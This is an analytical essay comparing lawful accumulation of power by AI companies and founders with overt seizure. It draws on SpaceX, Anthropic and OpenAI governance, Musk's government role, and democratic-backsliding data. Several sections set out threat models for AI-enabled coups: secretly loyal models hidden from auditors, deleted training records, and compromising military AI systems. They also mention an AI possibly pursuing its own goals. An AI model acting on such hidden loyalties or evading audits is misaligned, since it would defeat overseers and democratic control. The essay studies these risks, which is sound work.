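SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put Musk's voting power at about 83.6% after the June 2026 share sale. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns more than 90% of those shares. Pension funds objected that he could be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026). Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal rule "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX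 filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

SpaceX has also weakened the courts as a check on Musk. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his $56 billion pay deal at Tesla, his car company, in a case brought by a shareholder who owned nine shares. Delaware's supreme court restored the deal in December 2025, but by then Musk had moved Tesla to Texas. SpaceX is also a Texas company, and its bylaws require most disputes to go to a new business court there or to arbitration. Law professor Ann Lipton told TechCrunch that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit" (*Forget 'TechnoKing'*, 2026).

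Nobody can overturn Musk at SpaceX, but in early 2024 he saw a reason to limit his own votes at Tesla, which has a single share class. He wanted about 25%, which he described as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which the founders' own company holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however little of Anthropic the founders own. On Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders each own about 240 million of roughly 17 billion shares, or about 10% in total, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. If their shares carried ten votes each, the remaining 2% would give them 17% of the votes. Under Anthropic's structure they would still have 50.1%, so their control depends less on keeping shares than Zuckerberg's does.

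It is weaker in other respects. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at their company. Above all, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not have a financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and those four could dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes.

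There are several reasons to doubt that they would:

- The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts" on their character, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports.
- The founders can overrule the trust if employees, who have a special share class of their own, side with them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing.
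- The trust has no authority over daily management, and Frazier found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.
- Shareholders can sue trustees who harm the company, but would hardly sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable. The Harvard Law Review makes this point in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

OpenAI gives its insiders the least formal power of the four. Its foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. But many people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors are often supervising themselves. As a partial remedy, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Under OpenAI's procedures, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates initially decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

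### Altman's removal and return

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last. They removed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board governed a nonprofit, so there were no shareholders to overrule it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and Altman owned no shares. Four days after the dismissal, he had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

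Staff and Microsoft pushed OpenAI's board to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, that might have fallen through without him. The directors had the legal authority to refuse, but they would have been left running a company with almost no employees.

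*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers with a large stake in a company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against profit-seeking shareholders but left themselves exposed to everyone else who gains from profit. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its recent share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so it now depends less on any single investor. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its suppliers will still matter a great deal.

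One failed dismissal is limited evidence. The directors never gave the staff a specific reason, and an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety. If the directors had accused Altman of something concrete, more employees might have supported them. Altman also made concessions by accepting the review and returning without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024.

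His power in those four days came from people who were willing to follow him and could have changed their minds. In a company where AI systems did most of the research, a threat by 700 employees to leave would do little to save a popular chief executive or stop a reckless one, and the formal votes would matter much more.

### Elon Musk and Starlink

Musk has combined more kinds of influence than any other insider. SpaceX is the US government's primary launch provider and runs about 9,600 satellites for its internet service, Starlink. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records. Musk now controls rockets, a communications network, a social network and a frontier AI developer through his votes in one company. He also spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly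 to help Donald Trump.

Elon Musk's power over Starlink mattered most in Ukraine. SpaceX switched the service on there within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, after a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter, and the army came to depend on it. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, but that he would have done it if President Biden had ordered it. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut off existing coverage, then corrected himself because there had been none in the area.

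Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025. Citing three people familiar with the order, it reported that Musk had told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost contact with their drones. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate.

The refusal over Crimea is easier to defend. SpaceX had no contract to support such attacks, and few people would want a private company to join a naval attack on its own initiative. But Musk alone made the decision. Ukraine's elected government couldn't appeal it, and nobody at SpaceX could overrule him. The Pentagon reduced this problem in 2023 by contracting for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave an elected government more say. Still, in March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off,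 and then promised never to do so. On the republican account, that promise resembles a kind master's restraint, because Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to.

### Musk in government

On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team inside the White House. Musk led it as a "special government employee", a status that let him keep running his companies but limited him to 130 days of government work a year. Trump publicly said Musk was in charge, but a White House official told a court that Musk was only an adviser with no authority to make decisions. If both were right, Musk directed the cuts without holding an office that a court or Congress could call to account.

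DOGE staff gained access to personnel, payment and benefits systems across the government. They helped cancel contracts, push out tens of thousands of employees and close USAID, the foreign aid agency. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled that Musk's part in closing USAID probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within two weeks.

Musk's companies had business with many of the agencies he was cutting. Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee estimated that the companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal investigations and disputes when Trump took office. This estimate, which came from political opponents, shows a conflict of interest but doesn't show how many cases Musk got dropped. He got some of what he wanted, but not all of it.

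| What Musk or his companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| $2 trillion in federal spending cuts | DOGE claimed about $175 billion by the time he left, with many errors; total spending rose that year |
| The end of USAID | It formally closed on 1 July 2025 |
| More military launches | SpaceX won $5.9 billion of a $13.7 billion award in April 2025 |
| Rural broadband subsidies for Starlink | In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a preference for fibre cables in a $42 billion programme |
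| Lower tariffs | Trump raised them |
| His ally Jared Isaacman as head of NASA | Trump withdrew the nomination in May 2025, then renominated him in November |
| Defeat of Trump's budget bill | It passed in July 2025 and ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars |

The gains in this table weren't necessarily favours. SpaceX had the best launch record of any bidder, and Republicans had wanted to open the broadband programme to satellites before Musk joined the government.

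Voters and car buyers probably did more to shorten Musk's time in government than any official whose job was to supervise him. He left on 30 May 2025 because his 130 days ran out, not because a court or a vote in Congress removed him, but he had been losing influence for months. In March, Trump told his cabinet that department heads, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. In April, a candidate for Wisconsin's supreme court lost by ten points after Musk and groups he funded had spent more than $20 million to help him. Tesla's profit fell by 71% in the first quarter as protesters gathered at its showrooms, and Musk told investors that he would spend more time on the company.

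### The quarrel of June 2025

Within a week of leaving the administration, Musk called the budget bill a "disgusting abomination". On 5 June he wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump replied that the easiest way to save billions was to cancel Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, at the time the only American spacecraft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat the same evening, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off.

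Neither man carried out his threat, though both had reason to fear the other. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, wiping out about $150 billion of its market value, and SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and operate satellites. The government, in turn, depended on SpaceX. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials reviewed the company's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. When Trump cut off Anthropic in 2026, within a day of its refusal, it had competitors that could take over. SpaceX had few such competitors, and it kept its contracts through a much more personal fight. A month after that quarrel, xAI won its own Pentagon contract.

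Officials could reduce this dependence by paying for alternatives, but those take years to develop. The Washington Post reported that NASA and the Pentagon had urged SpaceX's competitors to speed up their work. Boeing's capsule had malfunctioned on its first crewed test flight in 2024, and its two astronauts eventually came home on SpaceX's Dragon.

At most companies, a chief executive who threatened to abandon the largest customer over a personal quarrel would soon have to explain himself to the board. Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes when he made such a threat, so the directors could advise him but not dismiss him. When SpaceX sold shares to the public a year later, investors accepted even less power to restrain him.

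## Which route is more likely

In most of the nine cases, a company or its owners gained influence through steps that were legal or went unpunished at the time, and none of the cases is a coup by a company.

| Case | Power gained | Means | Who could have stopped it | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Pacific and Standard Oil | Control of rail rates and oil refining | Lobbying, favours, new corporate forms, some bribery | Regulators, prosecutors, voters | Largely, after about 31 years; the owners stayed rich |
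| Hungary under Orbán | Control of courts, election rules and much of the press | New laws, public contracts | Voters; the EU, by withholding money | Formal power, after 16 years; fortunes mostly not |
| AI in the US government | Agencies' dependence, above all on Palantir | Sales, some nearly free or without competition | Contracting officers, Congress | No |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | A say in military use of Claude; then a way to punish a supplier | Contract terms; blacklisting | The Pentagon; courts and Congress | Anthropic's limits, yes; the blacklisting, partly |
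| State laws and the White House accord | Milder rules and more time | Lobbying, lawsuits, voluntary promises | Legislators, governors | No, but governments remain free to act |
| 2026 midterms | Some sway over what candidates dare to propose | $79 million from super PACs | Voters; Congress, through disclosure rules | Most of the money in close races backed losers |
| The race with China | Nvidia's permission to export advanced chips | Security arguments, a share of the revenue | Congress, the Commerce Department | Not by Washington; Beijing limits deliveries |
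| Control over information | The ability to slant answers and feeds | Edited instructions, ranking rules | Users, journalists, European regulators | Grok's slant, mostly within days; the effects of X's feed lasted longer |
| Founders' personal power | Musk's control of Starlink and his role in government | Voting shares, donations, a temporary post | Boards, the president | He left the government but kept the companies |

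Even when someone broke the law, as the Southern Pacific did with its land sales, judges could still rule against the offender. A successful coup would have prevented such rulings.

The AI cases all took place within about two years, much faster than the historical ones. One edit to Grok's instructions changed its answers within hours. But it's too early to know which of these gains will last as long as the Southern Pacific's did.

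Resistance usually came from people with money or work at stake, such as freight customers, rival oil producers and startups that wanted cheap Chinese models. Officials with the formal power to act often waited until voters or businesses pushed them. Property outlasted political favour in Hungary, and so did Standard Oil's shares and Musk's votes at SpaceX.

These cases are weak evidence about how rare seizures are, because they wouldn't include a secret plot that is still under way. Larger collections of political cases are a better guide.

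### How democracies end

Coups are uncommon, and they cluster in particular countries. *Coups and regimes* lists 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. The data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were about 4 attempts per 100 country-years. Bolivia had 23 of the attempts.

Overt seizure of power has become less likely in democracies. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) shows that the chance of a successful coup against a democracy dropped to nearly zero in the early 2000s and then rose slightly. Self-coups, in which elected leaders suspend the constitution outright, also became less likely. There were five in the 1990s but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

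Rich, old democracies have been safer still. Writing in Good Authority, the political scientist Daniel Treisman found that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000 per person, or after surviving for 65 years. He estimated the risk of breakdown in the United States in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year. At that rate, the risk of breakdown by any route over 20 years would be about 0.7%. His model uses income, growth, political history and neighbouring countries, so it doesn't account for a president's behaviour or a new technology. According to Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Treisman also thought that the quality of American democracy could plausibly erode without a breakdown.

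When democracies decline, elected leaders are now usually responsible. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) identifies 75 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy's score fell by at least a tenth of the full scale. Of the 28 before 1994, military coups caused 39%, self-coups 32% and foreign invasions 29%. In 33 (70%) of the 47 between 1994 and 2017, leaders who had come to power legally gradually eroded democracy.

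Every sudden episode ended in the breakdown of democracy. Of the 33 gradual ones, 18 had ended that way by 2017, five had stopped short of breakdown and ten were still under way. These figures overstate how often coups end democracy, because a coup that fails within a day barely changes a country's score and never enters the data. A leader who weakens one regulator and then loses an election doesn't enter the data either, so the 18 breakdowns are a poor guide to how often a first lawful step leads to the end of democracy. However, *How democracies prevail* (2021) found that once a serious decline is under way, only about one democracy in five avoids breakdown.

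The V-Dem Institute scores countries using the judgements of several thousand experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so. The United States is among the 44, and only six countries have had a larger one-year fall since 2000, five after military coups and one after a self-coup. The US score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections held steady. Expert scores can reflect alarm as well as events, but if these are roughly right, an elected leader can weaken a democracy about as fast as some coups do.

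The report also classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. Hungary's price-adjusted income was well above $22,000 per person, so Treisman's rule may already have failed once. But Hungarian voters removed Orbán less than four months later, so the label is debatable.

A V-Dem policy brief reports that over the past 30 years, 54% of the democracies that broke down were later restored. Bermeo argued in 2016 that the newer forms of decline were easier to reverse than Cold War coups. Some recoveries are fragile, and Nord and colleagues cite Zambia as an example.

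### From governments to companies

All of these figures describe changes in how a country is governed, and presidents, prime ministers, generals or foreign armies were responsible for nearly all of them. A company that steered policy while elections stayed clean would hardly affect a country's score. Companies have occasionally taken territory by force, but far too rarely to calculate a rate. The most famous of them, the British East India Company in Bengal, had its own army.

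Lührmann and Lindberg argue that sudden, illegal moves provoke opposition at home and abroad, while gradual legal ones give opponents fewer occasions to organise. This probably applies to AI companies too, so a company that wants influence has reason to prefer contracts to hacking.

The rates themselves don't carry over to companies. An elected leader starts with command of the police and the army and a majority that can change the law, while a company has to persuade or pay someone who has these things. This makes both routes harder for a company than for an elected leader. But company founders never have to face voters, as Orbán did every four years. A company's influence can also survive a change of government if both parties use its products.

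### Some power or permanent power

Lawful accumulation clearly yields some power more often than overt seizure does, since it has already done so in most of the nine cases. People often confuse this with the question of which route more often yields power that nobody can undo. A route that usually yields some power may almost never yield power of that kind.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second answer depends on guesswork. Suppose a seizure by a company's insiders needs five things to happen:

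1. The insiders decide to try.
2. Their AI becomes capable enough.
3. Nobody detects the plan.
4. AI systems loyal to them reach the armed forces.
5. The rest of the state gives in.

If an overt seizure requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, it succeeds 0.24% of the time. Suppose also that the company has a 60% chance of gaining large lawful influence, and that this influence has a small chance of becoming irreversible.

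| Invented assumptions | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure, five independent steps at 30% | 0.3⁵ | 0.24% |
| Lawful influence, 2% of it irreversible | 0.6 × 0.02 | 1.2% |
| Lawful influence, 0.2% of it irreversible | 0.6 × 0.002 | 0.12% |
| Seizure, first step 30%, each later step 60% once the previous one has succeeded | 0.3 × 0.6⁴ | 3.9% |

If 2% of lawful accumulations become irreversible, the lawful route is five times as likely as a seizure to produce irreversible power, but at 0.2% it is half as likely. The two routes are equally likely at about 0.4%, and nobody knows whether the true rate is above or below that. Even if the nine cases were a random sample and none ever became irreversible, they would be compatible with a rate as high as 28%. We would need roughly 750 such cases, none of them irreversible, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.4%.

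The seizure figure is also uncertain. The steps are probably linked, because an AI capable enough to plan a coup would also be better at hiding it. In the last row of the table, this link raises the chance sixteenfold, from 0.24% to 3.9%, well above both figures for the lawful route. But if early success alerts the authorities, the later steps become harder and the chance falls below 0.24%.

The comparison also treats every successful seizure as permanent, though historically some have been reversed. If half of seizures were later undone, roughly in line with V-Dem's record of restored democracies, the 0.24% figure for seizure would fall to 0.12%, equal to the lower figure for lawful accumulation.

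In August 2025, Davidson, the lead author of Forethought's coup report, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (*46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%. He called the number "very made up". He had imagined two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and rounded loosely. His figure includes coups by a president as well as by a company. It is about 15 times the 20-year risk implied by Treisman's model, mostly because of the changes Davidson expects AI to bring.

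### What advanced AI could change

AI would change overt seizure mainly by reducing the number of people it requires. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe that everyone else has already accepted it. Plotters seize radio stations to create that belief, but with AI-run forces they might not need it. Davidson thinks secretly controlling a tenth of the systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

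The chance of a seizure in the example is the product of the chances of five steps, so it is very sensitive to a change that affects all of them. If AI raised the chance of each step from 30% to 50%, the chance of a seizure would rise from 0.24% to 3.1%.

Davidson also gives reasons a company would find this harder than a president would. The company has the best AI by default, but it has to hide any loyalty it builds in, possibly for years. Someone could later invent a test that finds the loyalty in a stored copy of an old model. Armies will probably run on hundreds of specialised systems from different contractors, and a general-purpose model would have to compromise many of them without a reviewer noticing. A second AI company makes all of this riskier, since each could audit the other's models. The military could also let one company's AI control a robot and give another's the power to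 shut the robot down.

Advanced AI matters to lawful accumulation mostly because it could make gains harder to reverse, by removing the economic leverage that workers and the Southern Pacific's customers once had. If the irreversible share in the example rose from 0.2% to 2%, the lawful figure would be ten times as high.

A seizure requires AI that is superb in a few fields, such as hacking and military planning, while the loss of bargaining power requires AI that can replace a large part of the workforce. AI could plausibly gain the skills needed for a seizure years before it replaces that many workers. During those years, the risk of a seizure would be higher than before, but workers and customers could still resist a lawful accumulation of power.

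### Lawful gains as preparation for a seizure

The two routes may also be stages of a single process, in which gradual accumulation leads to overt seizure. Germany's decline in the 1930s is the best-known example. In Lührmann and Lindberg's data, its democracy eroded for three years, and then its score fell by 26% of the full scale in a single year, after Hitler had taken office legally. Someone assessing the country each year would have classed the decline as gradual until 1933.

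An AI company could complete some of the hardest steps of a seizure through ordinary business. In the example, the company has a 30% chance of getting its AI into the armed forces. If the military had already bought the systems, that step would be nearly certain, and the chance of a seizure would rise from 0.24% to 0.81%, even if no one was planning a coup when they signed the contract. Any company able to attempt a seizure would probably already have large government contracts and allies in office, so almost any company coup would build on earlier lawful gains.

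The historical record suggests that a head of government would more often be the one to take power, with the company as supplier. Davidson points out that a president can act openly, while a company has to hide, and that current American law might allow military robots that simply obey the commander in chief. The company could sell such robots lawfully. Its insiders might expect to share the power and then find, like Khodorkovsky in Russia, that they had helped someone who no longer needed them.

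This mixed route is probably the most likely way for an AI company to contribute to irreversible power in the next few years. It doesn't require perfect secrecy or an economy without workers, and it begins with the kind of gradual erosion that now accounts for most declines. This judgement is tentative, and Hadshar lists the relative importance of power grabs and the gradual routes among the things she most wishes researchers understood better in her forum post *New 80k problem profile*.

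### Signs to watch for

Some future events would be evidence for one view over another.

| Event | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Auditors find a hidden loyalty in a model that a government already uses | A seizure is technically feasible |
| A company keeps a far stronger model to itself for a year or more | A few insiders could gain a decisive advantage |
| An agency tries to leave a supplier and gives up | Lawful gains are becoming hard to undo |
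| Congress overrides state AI laws permanently and sets no rules of its own | Lawful gains are becoming hard to undo |
| A company defies a court or regulator, and the government backs down | Lawful gains are turning into a seizure |
| The armed forces adopt AI that obeys one office-holder even when an order is illegal | The mixed route |
| Agencies change suppliers within months, and companies obey rulings against them | Lawful gains are still reversible |

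Some evidence already exists on both sides. The government found SpaceX's contracts hard to cancel, while civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview was only a mild version of the second sign, because the company shared the model with outside organisations.

Outsiders would see several of these signs only if companies had to disclose more. Hadshar suggests making it visible who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. That would help against both a secret plot and a slow accumulation of power.

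A lack of warning signs would be only mildly reassuring. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, and that officials may recognise a threshold only after passing it.

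## Which skeptical arguments fail against lawful accumulation

Several of the good reasons to doubt that an AI company's insiders could stage a coup depend on premises that no longer hold when nobody is breaking the law.

| Argument against a coup | What it assumes | Verdict if nobody breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone would expose the plotters | Success depends on a secret | Mostly fails |
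| The law would punish them | They commit a crime | Fails, though courts can still undo some gains |
| The state has the soldiers | Force decides the outcome | Fails for soldiers, partly holds for the state's other powers |
| The state would notice and act | Officials act once they notice | Mostly fails |
| Rival companies would block it | Rivals lose if the company wins | Holds only where the companies disagree |
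| The attempt would ruin the company | Failure is very costly | Mostly fails |
| Rich democracies don't have coups | The record covers this kind of power | Fails, though strong institutions still help |

### Exposure and punishment

A company coup would depend on keeping a large secret. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes what a company would have to hide if it built a secret loyalty into a model. Employees might examine the model with tools that outsiders don't have, and someone would have to delete the training records. The plotters would ideally include both the team that shapes the model's personality and the team that tests it for hidden goals, and any of these people could go to a journalist.

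Lawful accumulation mostly happens in public. Lobbyists report their spending every quarter. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that no one but Musk could remove him, and they still bought the shares. Exposure did work against things that companies hid. For example, xAI removed Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump the day users reported it. But when The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contracts, readers could object to what they learned, but no official was required to act on it.

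Employees also have less to reveal when a company gains power lawfully. Brookings' *Researchers united* points out that a few committed employees can influence what an AI company builds, because development takes many people, but that leaders control the budgets and can replace anyone who resigns. When employees pushed Google out of Project Maven, Palantir took over, so the protest changed which company gained power without reducing the military's reliance on a private supplier.

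The threat of prison is an even weaker deterrent to lawful accumulation. Treason requires making war on the United States or helping its enemies, and seditious conspiracy requires a plan to use force. Selling software to a ministry involves none of these, and giving money and then getting a meeting is usually not bribery.

Courts can still take away what a company has gained without sending its leaders to prison, as they did when they broke up Standard Oil. But they could break it up only because Congress had already passed the Sherman Act. A company that influences legislation can weaken this remedy before anyone tries to use it.

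### Soldiers and officials

AI companies have no armies and would lose a fight with the American state. This is a strong reason to doubt that a coup would succeed, but it doesn't apply to lawful accumulation, because military force is no use against a supplier that keeps to its contract. Restraining such a company depends on whether the state can use its other powers, such as cancelling contracts, refusing licences or changing the law.

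The Pentagon did use such powers against Anthropic. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic had until shortly before supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government was willing to cut off a supplier it had relied on heavily.

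Some government staff were less willing than their leaders to drop Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some military users were slow to comply, while others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. One IT contractor said that career staff hated the order because they had only just got people comfortable with AI. Parameter, a news site, reports that an official who ran technology at one federal agency planned to delay the switch, betting on a settlement.

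These anonymous accounts come from a few people and don't establish how common the resistance was, but they show a weakness in the argument that the state would win. A government acts through its employees, and if they prefer a company's product, they may delay carrying out an order against that company without anyone there asking them to. Some of the reluctance was also reasonable. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that people used to one model may keep checking for its mistakes while the replacement makes different ones.

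The argument that officials would notice and act is also weaker against lawful accumulation, because a contract renewal doesn't force a decision the way tanks in the street do. Even when people notice, effective action may not follow. California's voters noticed the railroad's power early enough to elect a commission with authority over its rates in 1879, but the commission did very little for decades.

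A better version of the argument is that governments adopt technology slowly, so officials would have years to react. When Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar replied that slow adoption worried her more than it reassured her, because an organisation that rarely adopts new technology has little practice at vetting it and may then rush when a rival country moves first. She would prefer a steady, medium pace. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil suggests that adoption can speed up suddenly, although giving staff a chatbot is much less dangerous than automating weapons.

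Hadshar also raised a problem that more time wouldn't fix. If one supplier's AI were far ahead, only that supplier's models might be able to check its systems, so officials would have to rely on the supplier to find out whether they could trust it.

### Rivals and the cost of failure

A coup by one AI company would be a disaster for the others, so they would have strong reason to stop it. Davidson thinks a plotter would need to get its AI into the armed forces ahead of its competitors, because a coup becomes much less certain if another company controls half the systems. Competition offers less protection against power gained through ordinary sales, because two companies can each supply half of a government and both be hard to replace, as the Navy found with Microsoft and Amazon.

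Rivals still check each other where their interests conflict. The two super PAC networks spent heavily against each other over Alex Bores, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. But OpenAI was also among several companies that quietly urged the Pentagon to withdraw the designation because they feared the government could do the same to them, according to a New York Times report that Parameter summarises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also had large financial ties to Anthropic, even though Google sells a competing model.

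The companies may well have been right in this case, since a court found one of the two designations illegal. But they could also unite against a tax or compulsory audits, and nobody in the industry would have a reason to oppose them. Rivalry therefore protects the public better against one dominant company than against a dominant industry.

The cost of failure differs even more between the two routes. Suppose insiders own a company worth $1 trillion, would lose all of it in a failed coup, and have a 3.9% chance of success, the highest figure in the earlier invented example. The gamble pays on average only if success is worth more than

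$1 trillion × (0.961 ÷ 0.039) ≈ $25 trillion

and that leaves out the prospect of prison. Now compare the $36 million that Leading the Future's network spent on races in 2026. If a law it wanted were worth $10 billion to its donors (another invented figure), the spending would pay for itself by raising the law's chance of passing by 0.36 percentage points. If the campaign failed, the donors would be out $36 million and could try again in two years.

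Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested another deterrent. Insiders who built a secretly loyal AI would have to wonder whether it was loyal to them or pursuing its own goals, and even a 5% chance that it was pursuing its own goals might deter an executive with a comfortable life. Davidson was only partly convinced, because he expects companies to deploy AI widely despite such doubts. For the same reason, this fear probably won't slow ordinary sales much.

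Investors who would stop a reckless chief executive from attempting a coup may push him towards lawful accumulation. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point: if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who kept the money coming in. A chief executive who turned down a large government contract to avoid gaining too much influence could face the same pressure.

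Lawful influence can still reduce a company's profit substantially if the public turns against the company, as happened to Tesla in 2025. But Tesla survived, and Musk kept control of his companies.

### The record of rich democracies

Mature democracies have been robust against military coups, as Davidson accepts, but that record covers changes of regime, and a company can dominate a policy for decades without causing one. The Southern Pacific largely controlled California's freight rates for about thirty years, and a database of coups would not include this.

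Courts, a free press and prosperous citizens contributed to the good record, and they still make it harder to seize power and easier to take back power that a company gained lawfully. It is less clear how well they would protect a country with advanced AI, because every democracy in the data had an economy that depended on human labour. Hadshar points out that the shift from hunting and gathering to farming let families accumulate wealth and produced much more hierarchical societies. A shift away from human labour might be as large, and the twentieth-century record can't show how democratic institutions would work after it.

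### Doubts that do fit the gradual route

Other skeptical arguments don't depend on anyone attempting a coup, and they are harder to answer.

**Money buys less than people fear.** The 2026 elections support this argument, since most AI money in close races backed losers, and so does older research on campaign contributions. The best reply is that companies gain influence in other ways, such as supplying agencies with software or advising officials who know less than they do. Money could also become more useful. Hadshar notes that even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into work today, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and cooperate badly in very large groups. AI workers could be copied for the price of computing power. 80,000 Hours imagines a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, including offers of AI help with re-election, but admits that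 nobody knows how well this would work. The argument holds for elections so far but is much weaker for government contracts, where low prices and early access have already given companies a strong position.

**The public pushes back.** Voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure in November 2026, and Hungarian voters had removed Orbán that April. Qureshi pointed out that rich democracies let retired and unemployed people vote, so political rights don't depend on having a job. Hadshar agreed that the United States was unlikely to take the vote away, and she expects governments to share some of the wealth from AI. But she worries that people who live on state payments would lose the leverage that comes from work, even though they could still vote.

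That concern is speculative and doesn't outweigh the evidence from 2026. Public resistance is probably the best current reason to doubt that AI companies will come to dominate American politics, though it is much more effective over electricity bills than over the details of an auditing rule.

**Cheap and open models weaken any one supplier.** A company can't charge much for a model if customers can download one that is almost as good. 80,000 Hours adds that progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on running models for longer on each problem, which could allow many more companies to compete at the frontier. Hadshar replies that the same model is worth more to whoever can run more copies. If a company has a thousand times as many chips as a university, a free model gives it roughly a thousand times as many AI workers.

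Open models also can't replace a better model that a company withholds. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that companies now decide, without clear rules or democratic accountability, who gets the strongest models. It predicts that states will treat access as a matter of sovereignty, because a country may need an American company's best model to defend its networks. So open models limit what a supplier can charge for ordinary work, but they do less to reduce the power a supplier gets from restricted models, and very little to reduce the power it gets from platforms such as Maven.

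Skeptics argue that governments dominate their contractors. The blacklisting of Anthropic is strong evidence for this, and an appeals court upheld the part of the blacklisting that matters most to the military. SpaceX is the best counterexample, because officials found that they couldn't do without most of its contracts. The argument therefore holds wherever the government has a good substitute, as it currently does for chatbots. Even there, it is only partly reassuring, because a president who can easily punish companies may also force them to help him remove checks on his power.

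### Whether this is just ordinary politics

The last objection, which is partly about terminology, is that lawful influence is ordinary politics. If critics call every successful lobbying campaign a power grab, the phrase loses its meaning, and a government could use it as an excuse to silence people it dislikes. On this view, an AI company that persuades Congress has won an argument, and its opponents should try harder to persuade Congress themselves.

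*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The objection is tempting because any group that wins a contested vote has power by this definition, so a critic of lawful accumulation needs something more to explain what is wrong with it. The article also accepts that not every kind of AI-enabled concentration is an extreme risk.

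One reply is that AI companies are starting to set the rules as well as compete under them. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* argues that dominant firms in earlier industrial eras had great economic influence, but public authorities largely kept control of market rules. This contrast looks too sharp, since California's railroad commissioners let the Southern Pacific shape the rates they were supposed to set. Companies have long influenced the rules that bind them, so doing the same isn't enough to take AI companies' conduct outside ordinary politics.

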